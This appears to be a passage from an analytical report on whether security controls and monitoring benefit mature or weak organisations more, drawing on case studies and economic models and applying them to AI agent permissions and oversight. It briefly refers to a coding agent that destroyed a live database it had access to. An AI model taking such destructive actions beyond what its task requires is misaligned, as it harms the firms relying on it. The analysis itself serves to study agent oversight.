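### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common attacks from the internet. The scheme certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, control of user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

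Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2015 analysis by Such and colleagues, who judged that the scheme's five controls would deal with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, Such and colleagues found that the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly dealt with another 29%.

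Supporters most often quote the finding that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W for the National Cyber Security Centre, gives a later figure of 92% from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. Neither figure is accompanied by the number of claims per hundred organisations, so we can't work out how much loss the controls prevented. The figures also aren't broken down by how well prepared the organisations were before certification.

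Selection is a bigger problem, because the insurance comparison holds the policy constant but not the kind of organisation that takes up the scheme. About 31% of large private businesses in the UK hold a certificate, compared with 12.6% of medium-sized ones, 3.8% of small ones and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. If weak organisations gain most from the scheme, most of them are not getting that benefit. Small and very small organisations still hold more than two thirds of the certificates because there are so many of them.

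Certified organisations may be more careful than uncertified ones. Pye Tait Consulting asked 606 current and former users of the scheme to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they would have put each control in place without it, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If those ratings were accurate, the insurer was largely comparing careful organisations with less careful ones. But Pye Tait Consulting suspected that the users overestimated themselves. The most common main reason for first certifying, which 35% gave, was that government contracts required it, and a firm that certifies for that reason needn't be especially careful.

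The evaluation relied heavily on users' confidence and didn't measure successful attacks, which are infrequent and which organisations are often reluctant to disclose. It found that 82% of users were confident the controls improved their protection against common threats. Confidence is a poor measure here because organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly sure of their own security.

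Selection is less of a problem when someone else imposes the controls. In 2023 the wealth manager St. James's Place began requiring its partners, a network of more than 2,800 independent businesses, to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*, published by Government Technology, quotes the company's divisional director of cyber security, who reported about 80% fewer security incidents among the partners. This is the company's own count before and after the change, with no similar network for comparison. The partners also had the support of a capable organisation. St. James's Place had been certifying its central business since 2016, according to IASME, which runs the scheme.

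Organisations may need some help even with basic controls. Kirbys, a small law firm in the 2024 evaluation, asked its IT supplier to explain some of the scheme's technical language.

### Encryption in American hospitals

Those who think controls need a mature organisation can accept all the evidence about login checks and still object that these checks are unusually easy to run. Microsoft and Google maintain them, and the customer only has to leave them on. Most access controls require the organisation itself to keep an inventory, choose the correct settings and maintain them regularly. Cyber Essentials, for example, requires that each account reach only the applications, computers and networks its user needs, so somebody has to know what those are.

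Upkeep can be a large job. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) says the company removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants from its own systems. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) argues that lasting security comes from culture, accountability and secure defaults, not from tools alone. Both sides could cite this argument, since the case for weak organisations also recommends secure defaults.

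*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) is the hardest evidence to reconcile with that argument. Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008 and compared their use of encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with a key can read it, with public reports of lost patient data. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had a publicised loss. After adjusting for size, spending and other software, hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one.

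Hospitals with more sensitive data might both buy encryption and lose more data, so Miller and Tucker used an exception in some state laws as an instrument. Many states required firms to tell customers about lost data, but some excused firms whose lost data were encrypted, which gave hospitals an extra reason to buy encryption. The increase was larger with this instrument, at 1.5 percentage points. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals that encrypt because of a legal incentive may do it less thoroughly than those that want to protect their patients.

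The increase came mainly from lost equipment and from fraud by insiders. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff take less care of a laptop when they believe its data are safe, and that managers relax their control over who inside the hospital can read what. Encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the key. In one case, a thief took a nurse's laptop, which held details of 28,400 patients, from the back of a car. The nurse had kept the username and password with it.

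Miller and Tucker show that an organisation can buy a well-regarded control and see no fall in the incidents it wanted to prevent. They don't show that encryption harms patients. They counted publicised losses, and a lost laptop may do no damage if nobody can read its data, so total harm could have fallen while losses rose. The hospital survey recorded whether a hospital used encryption but not how widely. They also had no data on staff training or access management, so they couldn't test whether encryption worked better in hospitals that were good at both.

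### Which controls for agents work unattended

A login check differs from encryption in two ways that matter for AI agents. First, a provider can use much the same test for every customer to verify that the user is the account holder. Second, when the settings are too strict, people who can't log in complain at once, whereas a badly kept encryption key goes unnoticed until someone loses a laptop.

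The table sorts some controls on agents by what the organisation using the agent would have to know.

| Control | Who can set it | What the deployer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity for anyone who gives the agent instructions | Provider | Almost nothing |
| Access keys that expire after an hour | Provider | Almost nothing |
| Running the agent's commands on an isolated copy of the files | Provider | Which results to copy back |
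| Asking a person to approve each deletion | Provider | Whether the deletion is safe |
| A list of tools the agent may use | Deployer | Which tools each task needs |
| Separate permissions for each database | Deployer | Which databases are live and who relies on them |

The first two are close to a login check, and a firm with no security staff would get most of their benefit. The last two are more like encryption. Approval requests are easy to misclassify because a provider can turn them on for everybody, as with a login check. But they prevent harm only if the person who answers can recognise a dangerous request, which makes them part of a chain, much like alerts.

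Least privilege is the test case because it works without supervision once it is set up, but setting it up takes knowledge. If the coding agent in Antipov's report had been given a login that opened only the test database, it could not have destroyed the live one, even at night with nobody watching. But only someone at the firm could have set up that login, because a provider can't tell from outside which database is the test one and which is live.

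When an agent has too little access, it stops working and somebody notices, but excess access causes no visible problem until the agent makes a mistake. Permissions therefore tend to grow in firms where nobody reviews them.

A provider can avoid part of this problem by starting every agent with no write access and letting the customer add it. Suppose an unready firm has an agent that can write to 20 systems but needs only four, and access to each system adds 5 to the firm's expected yearly loss, for a total of 100. A ready firm with the same agent has already cut the list to six, so its expected loss is 30. If the provider resets both agents to no write access, the ready firm grants four and saves 10. The unready firm's programmers aren't sure what the agent needs, so they grant ten and save 50. The default therefore helps the unready firm five times as much, even though its staff made a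 worse decision.

If those programmers get tired of the requests and grant all 20, the firm saves nothing. Microsoft's 94% suggests that customers leave a default on when it adds a few seconds to login. They have much more reason to switch off a default that stops an agent halfway through a job.

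## The case that it depends on how control and organisation are linked

People who think controls need a mature organisation tend to cite alerts, while people who think weak organisations gain most tend to cite login checks and write blocks. A third position is that both groups are right about their own examples. On this view, readiness raises the return on controls that depend on the organisation's own efforts, such as alerts, and lowers the return on controls that work independently of them, such as write blocks. We can often tell which kind a control is before collecting any data.

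### Chains and layers

The case for mature organisations relied on a chain model, in which monitoring prevents harm only if it flags an incident, with probability $m$, and someone then acts on the flag in time, with probability $r$. If $H$ is the yearly harm at stake, the expected loss is $H(1 - mr)$, so monitoring saves $Hmr$, which rises with $r$.

Now suppose that monitoring triggers an automatic shutdown, so that $m$ is the chance that it stops the harm. Let $r$ be the chance that the organisation stops the harm by itself, for example by restoring a backup. Harm gets through only if both fail, and the expected loss is

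$$H(1 - m)(1 - r).$$

Without monitoring, the loss is $H(1-r)$, so monitoring saves $Hm(1-r)$, which falls as $r$ rises. The table gives the savings when $H$ is 100 and $m$ is 0.8.

| $r$ | Saving in a chain | Saving with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 8 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. The cross-derivative of the saving is $H$ in a chain and $-H$ with layers, so monitoring and readiness are complements in a chain and substitutes with layers. The earlier example of the write block and backups fits the layer formula exactly, with $m = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$. The alerts and response team fit the chain formula only roughly, because in a strict chain neither would save anything without the other.

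Engineers use the same algebra for machines. In his lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand describes Zygmund Birnbaum's measure of how fast a system's reliability rises as one part becomes more reliable. If two parts both have to work, the gain from improving the first is $p_2$, the reliability of the second. If either part is enough, the gain is $1 - p_2$. Rausand concludes that one should improve the weaker part when both are needed, but the stronger part when either is enough.

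If a firm's alerts catch 80% of incidents and its staff act on 20% of alerts, raising the response rate by ten percentage points stops 8 more incidents in every 100, while raising the detection rate by ten points stops only 2 more. If the firm instead had two independent layers of control, one stopping 80% of incidents and the other 20%, it would gain more by improving the stronger one. Ten more points there would stop 8 more incidents in every 100, compared with 2 for the weaker layer, because the stronger layer's failure rate would halve from 20% to 10%.

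These formulas assume that the parts fail independently, but safeguards often don't. An agent with the right to delete a database may also have the right to delete its backups. If the write block and the backups failed together as often as possible, the loss with both would be 40 instead of 20, and the block would add nothing for a firm with backups. But no pattern of shared failures can turn layers into complements, because in a ready organisation the control only helps with harm that the organisation would have let through, which can't be more than all the harm that the control stops.

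The same control can also be linked to different parts of readiness in different ways. The write block forms a chain with the firm's inventory, because it relies on the inventory to work, and a layer with the firm's backups, which can still protect the firm if the block fails.

A more general worry is that "it depends" can explain any result after the fact. To test the position, a researcher would have to classify how each control is linked to the organisation before seeing the results. An alert that only sends an email should save more in firms with somebody on call, and an automatic shutdown should save more in firms without tested backups. The reverse result would count against the position.

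### Why moderately ready organisations may gain most

Readiness usually does both jobs at once. An organisation with people to answer alerts probably also has backups and narrow permissions. Suppose that a single number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 is both the chance that staff act on a flag and the share of harm that the organisation contains anyway. Without monitoring, the loss is $H(1-\rho)$. Monitoring flags a share $m$ of what remains, and staff act on a share $\rho$ of the flags, so monitoring saves

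$$Hm\rho(1-\rho).$$

The table uses $m = 0.8$ again. The last column shows the case where readier organisations also deploy more AI, so the harm at stake is $200\rho$ instead of 100. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Readiness $\rho$ | Loss without monitoring ($H = 100$) | Share of that loss prevented | Saving | Saving if $H = 200\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 16% | 12.8 | 5.1 |
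| 0.5 | 50 | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 72% | 7.2 | 13.0 |

The organisation in the middle gains most, because the least ready one ignores most of its flags and the readiest has little harm left to prevent. If $H$ is 100 and monitoring costs 10 a year, the readiest organisation is the only one of the three that shouldn't buy it. But the percentage reduction in harm rises with readiness, so a study that reported only percentages would wrongly suggest that monitoring pays best in the readiest organisations.

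Rausand applies the same formula to a three-part system in which one part must always work and the other two back each other up. Improving one of the backup parts helps only when the essential part works and the other backup has failed, which has probability $p_1(1-p_2)$. Similarly, monitoring helps only when response works and containment has failed.

The savings peak before full readiness only if a fully ready organisation would contain more than half the harm. If it contained only half, the three savings (with $H = 100$) would be 14.4, 30 and 39.6, and those who argue that mature organisations benefit most would be right.

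The result also depends on using one number for both the ability to act on flags and the ability to contain harm. With $H = 100$, a firm that acts on 90% of flags but contains only 20% of harm saves 57.6 from monitoring. A firm that acts on 20% of flags and contains 90% of harm saves 1.6, although its average readiness is the same.

Response can also get worse as detection improves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people monitor an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how rushed or tired they are. Suppose a better detector raises $m$ from 0.8 to 0.9, but the extra alerts tire the staff and $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In a chain, the saving then drops from 40 to 36.

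### Do ready organisations give AI more authority?

The readiest organisation gains least when the harm at stake, $H$, is fixed at 100, but the least ready one gains least when the harm grows with readiness ($H = 200\rho$). So it matters how authority exposure varies with readiness.

A firm that can contain damage has a reason to let its agents do more. Individuals seem to do something similar. Users of the coding agent Claude Code give it more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. But experienced users may trust the agent more without being any better at containing its mistakes.

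In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), by contrast, several safety-critical organisations said they deliberately restrict AI to completing code inside components that people have defined. Another organisation lets agents help write requirements, code and tests and analyse legal documents, while people mostly oversee the work. The safety-critical organisations are probably also the better prepared ones, so the harm at stake could fall as readiness rises.

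Authority also varies within one organisation. One interviewee's employer runs autonomous agents to reverse-engineer old software but leaves the important architectural decisions to people. A single value of $H$ for the whole organisation would hide this difference.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much authority a firm gives its AI agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) catalogued 177,436 public tools that let agents read, analyse or change other systems. The catalogue shows what agents could reach, but a researcher would also need to know which tools each firm has connected and what permissions it has granted.

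### A model in which the firm chooses how much to deploy

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, treats the harm at stake as something the firm partly controls. Gordon and Loeb's firm took the threat as given and chose only its security spending. Choi's firm also chooses how widely to deploy AI. Its profit is

$$\pi = (\theta + \mu)\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta - d.$$

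Here $\alpha$ is how widely the firm deploys AI, $\theta$ is how capable the AI is, and $d$ is spending on defence. The first term is what the AI produces. The second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss from a breach, where $\alpha/(\alpha+d)$ is the chance of a breach and $\lambda\alpha\theta$ is the damage if one happens. Wider deployment therefore raises both.

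Choi separates two kinds of maturity. The first, $\mu$, covers standard processes, redesigned workflows and learning, and it makes AI more productive without affecting breach damage. The second is containment, which comes from separated data and narrow privileges and lowers $\lambda$. Firms build containment over years, so Choi treats $\lambda$ as fixed when the firm chooses $\alpha$ and $d$. Here $d$ includes monitoring, incident response and the day-to-day enforcement of access rules.

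To find the best level of defence, set the marginal benefit of $d$ equal to its marginal cost of 1:

$$\frac{\lambda\theta\alpha^2}{(\alpha+d)^2} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad d^* = \alpha\left(\sqrt{\lambda\theta} - 1\right).$$

This holds when $\lambda\theta$ is more than 1. Otherwise the first dollar of defence saves less than a dollar and the firm spends nothing. Putting $d^*$ back into the profit function and maximising over $\alpha$ gives the best level of deployment:

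$$\alpha^* = \theta + \mu + 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}.$$

The table shows what happens as containment improves, with $\theta = 4$ and $\mu = 2$.

| $\lambda$ | Deployment | Total defence | Defence per unit deployed | Expected breach loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |

Cutting $\lambda$ from 2.25 to 1 triples deployment and raises total defence from 2 to 3, but halves the defence per unit deployed. The better-contained firm also expects twice the breach losses, because it uses more AI. Anyone who judged the firms by their losses would wrongly conclude that the worse-contained firm is better run. At $\lambda = 0.25$, containment is so good that the firm spends nothing on defending its AI.

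For a given amount of deployment, defence and containment are substitutes. The rise in total defence from 2 to 3 doesn't show that they are complements, because the best amount to spend on defence isn't the same as the return on it. Without defence, each unit of deployment costs the firm $\lambda\theta$ in expected losses. With the best defence, losses and defence together cost $2\sqrt{\lambda\theta} - 1$ per unit. Defence therefore returns $(\sqrt{\lambda\theta} - 1)^2$ per unit, which falls from 4 to 1 when containment lowers $\lambda$ from 2.25 to 1.

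The answer changes if the firm can adjust how much AI it deploys. If no defence were available, the firm with $\lambda = 2.25$ wouldn't deploy AI and would earn nothing, so being able to buy defence is worth 0.5 to it. The firm with $\lambda = 1$ would deploy 2 units and earn 2, so defence is worth 2.5 to it. Defence is worth nothing to the firm with $\lambda = 0.25$. The middle firm again gains most, though this measure counts extra output as well as prevented losses. A defender of mature controls could reasonably say that the extra output is the point of deploying AI, but someone interested only in safety would prefer the comparison with deployment held fixed.

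### The deployment paradox

Choi's main result is that better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. For the firm with $\lambda = 2.25$ and $\mu = 2$, the best deployment falls from 1 to 0.75 as capability rises from 1 to 2.25, and it recovers to 1 only when capability reaches 4. Over the same range, the firm with $\lambda = 1$ raises its deployment from 2 to 3. Choi calls the first pattern the deployment paradox. It happens when $\lambda$ is greater than both 1 and $\theta$, because the cost of breaches and defence then grows faster with capability than output does.

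A firm in this position may rationally keep an older model. Choi illustrates this with IBM's 2024 figures on the cost of data breaches, scaled so that the average is $\lambda = 1$. On this scale, $\lambda$ is 2 for health care and 0.71 for retail. With $\mu = 2$, a health-care firm would turn down an upgrade from $\theta = 0.5$ to $\theta = 2$, and a retailer would accept it. The exact cut-off depends on how Choi scales the numbers.

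This argument assumes that firms give more capable AI more authority. In the formula for damage, $\theta$ stands for the authority that comes with capability, not for capability itself. If a firm gave a better model the same narrow permissions as the old one, damage wouldn't rise with capability and the paradox would disappear. Choi presents the assumption as a condition that holds in some firms, and cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. As Choi acknowledges, the survey doesn't show that more capable agents get more privileges.

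The link may not be fixed. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a designer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability by deciding whether the user operates the agent, approves its actions or only observes. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* based permissions on the task's scope and risk and on the environment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should depend on current evidence about it, even when it is capable and has legitimate access. A firm that worked this way could adopt better models without the extra exposure, but it would have to keep collecting and judging the evidence, which takes a fairly mature organisation.

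Choi hasn't tested the model on data, and notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give AI at different levels of capability. A bigger limitation for the question of readiness is that $d$ combines monitoring with response, so the model can't be used to study a firm that buys alerts but has nobody to answer them. The model also concerns breaches, so it fits an attacker who takes over an agent better than an agent that deletes something by mistake. And it doesn't include AI that helps with defence, which could weaken the paradox.

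### Firewalls and intrusion detection

Older research on computer security separates access control, monitoring and response. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, described three layers: a firewall that keeps outsiders out, an intrusion detection system that raises alarms about people already inside, and staff who investigate by hand. They noted that controls in different layers may substitute for or complement each other. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, worked out when each happens.

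In their model, each user decides whether to hack the system, and the firm decides whom to investigate. In their numerical example, a hacker gains 8 from an undetected hack and pays a penalty of 10 if caught. An honest user is worth 50 to the firm. A hack costs the firm 100. An investigation costs 2 and recovers half of the damage.

Without a detection system, the firm investigates users at random. An investigation costs 2 and recovers 50 if the user is hacking, so it is worthwhile only if at least 4% of users hack. If fewer hacked, the firm would stop investigating and users would gain from hacking. If more hacked, the firm would investigate everyone and users would no longer gain from it. The hacking rate therefore settles at 4%.

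The firm can set its detection system to catch more hackers, but only by accepting more false alarms. Their formulas give these results for two settings:

| Detection system | Innocent users flagged | Users who hack | Firm's payoff per insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0% | 44.0 |
| Catches 50% of hackers | 25% | 5.9% | 42.1 |
| Catches 80% of hackers | 64% | 3.2% | 45.2 |

At the 50% setting, the firm is worse off than with no detection system, even though the system costs nothing in this model. The reason is deterrence, because hacking stops being worthwhile only once the chance of being caught reaches 80%, when the expected penalty (80% of 10) equals the gain of 8. With a system that flags 80% of hackers, the firm can deter hacking by investigating every flagged user and no one else. Those investigations are worthwhile if 4% of flagged users are hackers. Hackers are more common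 among flagged users than among all users, so only 3.2% of all users need to be hackers.

If a system catches 50% of hackers, hacking remains profitable even when the firm investigates every alarm. The firm therefore has to investigate some unflagged users as well, which is worthwhile only if at least 4% of them are hackers. Because the system has already flagged half of the hackers, the share of hackers among all users has to rise to 5.9% before the share among unflagged users reaches 4%.

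*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* reaches the same conclusion for a detection system on its own. The system always helps the firm aim its investigations, but its value is positive only when it detects enough to deter hackers. The amount of detection needed depends on what hackers gain and risk. This is a problem for the argument that weak organisations should rely on default settings, because a provider can use the same login check for every customer but can't set the right detection threshold without knowing what a hacker could gain from each one.

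The gain from detection is also largest when the cost of investigation, the closest thing to readiness in this model, is somewhere in the middle. At the 80% setting, the detection system adds 1.2 to the payoff per insider when an investigation costs 2, 8.3 when it costs 25, and 3.3 when it costs 45. When investigations are cheap, the firm already keeps hacking rare, so there is less for detection to improve. When they cost nearly as much as they recover, the firm gains little from knowing whom to investigate. But the model measures readiness only by cost. It assumes that every firm can buy as many investigations as it wants, including one for each of the 64% of innocent users who set off an alarm. A firm without the staff to do this would lose the deterrence.

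### When two controls are worse than one

Adding a firewall can also leave a firm worse off, even when the firewall and the detection system are each worth having alone. Using the same numbers, suppose that half of all users are outsiders and only 10% of those are legitimate. A badly configured firewall blocks 86% of the illegitimate outsiders but also 60% of the legitimate ones. Without a detection system, this firewall gains the firm about 0.45 per outsider compared with letting everyone in. If the firm already has the 80% detection system, adding the firewall loses it about 0.22 per outsider. Detection has already made outsiders less likely to hack, so blocking them prevents less harm, while turning away legitimate users costs slightly more.

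Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu call this a conflict, and show that it disappears when the firm configures both controls as well as possible. In their example, the best firewall setting without a detection system blocks 55% of illegitimate outsiders and 13% of legitimate ones. With a detection system, the best firewall setting is looser, blocking 49% of illegitimate outsiders and 9.5% of legitimate ones. The best detection setting is the same with or without a firewall. *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies*, the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern.

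Well-configured controls can still be either complements or substitutes, depending on what the firm would do without them. If it would let outsiders in anyway, a firewall reduces the number of people the detection system has to deal with, so the two are substitutes. If it would otherwise shut outsiders out as too risky, a firewall can make it worthwhile to let some in. The detection system then has more people to watch and deter, and the two can be complements.

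The same thing could happen with agents. If a firm already lets an agent write to its live data, a tighter permission list may leave less for its monitoring to catch. A more cautious firm might give the agent access for the first time because it can now limit that access, which would make its monitoring more useful. As in Choi's model, the complementarity comes from a firm taking on more exposure. The agent becomes more valuable, but total expected harm may still rise.

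Deterrence carries over less well because it requires someone who can be punished. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that detection may be worth less than their model suggests if penalties are hard to enforce. An employee who misuses an agent to copy customer records may well think about getting caught, but a coding agent that mistakes a live database for a test one doesn't weigh a gain against a penalty. An alert then helps only if someone or something stops the damage in time.

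## Whether monitoring helps when nobody is ready to respond

In the spring of 2021, criminals spent eight weeks inside the computer network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. The HSE's antivirus software detected them several times, but the HSE didn't act in time. The Department of Health and one hospital faced the same attackers in the same week and responded in time. If alerts help only when someone responds to them, the HSE should have gained almost nothing from its alerts.

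### The attack on Ireland's health service

The timeline comes from PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned. On 18 March an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. On 31 March the antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups often use, but it was set to record them and not to block them. On 7 May the intruders reached the HSE's servers, and the antivirus software flagged Cobalt Strike on six of them. Over the next few days the intruders also got into seven hospitals.

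The HSE noticed the server alerts only on 12 May, when its security supplier emailed about them and asked for a full scan. The HSE ran the scan, and the next day the supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, going back to 7 May. The HSE's security team then asked colleagues to restart the servers. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin had also warned the HSE on the evening of 12 May, but HSE staff investigated and wrongly concluded that the threat came from the hospital. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May the attackers released ransomware, which scrambles files so that their owner can't use them.

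The HSE switched off all its IT systems. That morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Recovering the servers took months, even though the attackers released a decryption key within a week. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the HSE's 2021 costs at €51 million, excluding the voluntary hospitals and much of the staff time.

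PwC found that no one person at senior executive or management level was responsible for cybersecurity at the HSE. The health service had more than 70,000 devices and about 15 full-time equivalent staff in cybersecurity roles, who lacked the expertise for the job. It had already paid for some response capacity through a contract with an outside firm for critical incidents, but nobody called on the firm. The HSE lacked someone who could recognise that Cobalt Strike on six servers was an emergency and whose job was to declare one.

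The table compares four organisations that had warnings before the ransomware ran. PwC calls two of the hospitals A and C, and the Comptroller and Auditor General identifies Hospital A as Beaumont.

| Organisation | Warning | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Antivirus alerts from 31 March, emails on 12 and 13 May | Scanned servers and requested restarts | Widespread encryption |
| Hospital C | Antivirus alerts on 10 May | Asked its supplier, who said the risk was low | Encryption |
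| Beaumont | Alerts of malicious activity by 12 May | Hired investigators, reset 4,500 passwords, changed its firewall | No widespread encryption |
| Department of Health | Call from its monitoring provider on 13 May | Hired investigators and installed blocking software the same day | Ransomware blocked on most systems |

The Department had about a day between its warning and the attack, which was enough time to respond. The HSE had 44 days from its first alert and a week from the alerts on its servers. PwC judged that a response like the Department's would probably have prevented the widespread encryption at the HSE.

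This comparison is better than most because the attackers and the timing were the same and every organisation had some warning, but it isn't an experiment. The HSE was much larger than the other organisations and its network let an intruder move freely, so containing the attack would have been harder there. The tools also differed. The HSE's antivirus only monitored its servers, while Beaumont's deleted the malicious software on several systems and the Department's new software blocked the ransomware automatically. Some of the difference may therefore come from automatic blocking, although the Department only had its blocking software because somebody had acted on an alert. PwC also did not review the attack on the Department, and its account of that attack relied partly on an interview with Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

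Investigators found that the attackers had exposed some of Beaumont's data, so its response prevented the encryption but came too late to keep the intruders out of its files. Hospital C noticed the attack two days before Beaumont warned the HSE, and it asked its supplier for expert advice. The supplier wrongly said the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, when the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files on two systems.

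Measures of detection speed would not capture any of this. The Comptroller and Auditor General compared the HSE with 550 organisations in an IBM study of data breaches. Those organisations took an average of 207 days to identify a breach and 70 to contain it. The HSE identified its breach in 57 days, but this doesn't show better detection, because it found out from the ransomware. It then took 130 days to contain and recover from the breach.

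### The intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email

Monitoring requires both a record of what happened and people who can use it. The HSE had the record. Some organisations affected by a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email had people who could have used a record, but didn't have one.

Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts without Microsoft noticing. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium licence with a detailed log of mailbox access. Its security staff had also written their own rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access in that log.

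The rule raised several alerts on 16 June 2023. Although it had given false alarms before and the activity could have been mistaken for normal activity, the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June. By then the intruders had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails.

Few if any of the other victims had bought the detailed log. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought buying it "would not have been enough", because few organisations analysed it closely and smaller ones would find that difficult. The State Department had spent three years dealing with unusual access to its mailboxes before it designed its alerts.

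The US Commerce Department had the opposite problem. Its security team called in the federal cybersecurity agency as soon as Microsoft told it about the intrusion. But Microsoft could only turn on detailed logging from that day forward, so the team couldn't examine what the intruders had already done. Microsoft first reported that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, and later found that they had been in Commerce's data since 6 June. British investigators had the same difficulty, because the British victims had no detailed logs for checking Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

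Commerce had people but lacked the record, the HSE had the record but lacked the right people, and the State Department had both. We would expect this pattern if monitoring and readiness are complements. But these organisations are well known because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often an unready organisation catches an intruder by luck.

Much of the benefit of the State Department's monitoring went to less ready organisations, which had neither the log nor the staff to read it. After the department's report, Microsoft found the 21 other organisations and shut the intruders out of all of them at once. A comparison of each organisation's own losses would miss this benefit and understate the value of monitoring.

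### The nurses of Udaipur

An experiment in Udaipur district in Rajasthan, India, comes closer to isolating the effect of the response, because the monitoring stayed in place while the response weakened. Rural health centres there were closed more than half the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, tested whether monitoring would bring the nurses to work. A local charity, Seva Mandir, gave randomly chosen centres a tamper-proof date and time stamp, which the nurse had to use on a register three times a day. The government agreed to cut the pay of any nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month, and to suspend her if it happened again.

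The charity monitored 33 single-nurse centres, on Mondays only, and left 39 centres as controls. Field staff measured attendance separately through unannounced visits.

| Nurse present on a Monday | Monitored centres | Control centres |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

Monitoring nearly doubled attendance in the first period but made no visible difference in the second, although the machines were still running. Nurses could claim "exempt days" for meetings, surveys and other official work, and their supervisors were supposed to verify the claims. Over time, the local health administration let nurses claim more and more of these days.

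This is probably the best evidence for the strong claim that monitoring brings no benefit without a response, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. Attendance at the monitored centres fell by 16 percentage points, while attendance at the control centres rose by 13, and exempt days can't explain the rise. Field staff made only 71 visits to the control centres on the relevant days, and none before September 2006. The estimated gap in the second period is about 3 points with a standard error of more than 10, so the data are consistent with no effect but also with a gain of 20 points.

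The charity also monitored a second nurse three days a week at 16 larger centres and used 12 others as controls. Averaged over all days from November to June, the monitored nurses were still present about 13 percentage points more often than the control nurses, but that gap had also closed by July 2007. The benefit seems to have faded gradually as nurses learned how much work they could miss without penalty.

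The health administration had the attendance records and the power to cut pay, but Banerjee and colleagues concluded that getting nurses to work was a low priority for it. Since the problem was not a shortage of skill or staff, readiness to respond has to include willingness. A company could have a well-trained security team and still get little from monitoring its AI agents if managers approve every exception the product teams ask for.

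Seva Mandir had done better in the schools it ran itself, where absence fell by half when it monitored teachers and tied their pay to attendance. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* points out that the charity had a control over its own schools that government schools lacked. The charity monitored both groups but could enforce the pay rules only for the teachers. The two groups also had different jobs and pay rules, so the contrast is only suggestive.

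Even a good response may not achieve the purpose of the monitoring. According to J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, the number of patients visiting the health centres did not rise while nurses were coming to work more often; people had got used to going elsewhere.

### Alarms on hospital wards

Hospitals have tested the response to alarms more directly. Patients on ordinary wards often show measurable signs of trouble, such as a change in pulse or breathing, before a cardiac arrest. In many hospitals, ward staff therefore watch for these signs and raise the alarm, and a team trained in critical illness comes to the bedside.

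In the MERIT trial, researchers randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team or to carry on as before. The 12 hospitals with teams spent four months training staff and then ran the teams for six months. The trial found no overall difference between the two groups in the combined rate of unexpected cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

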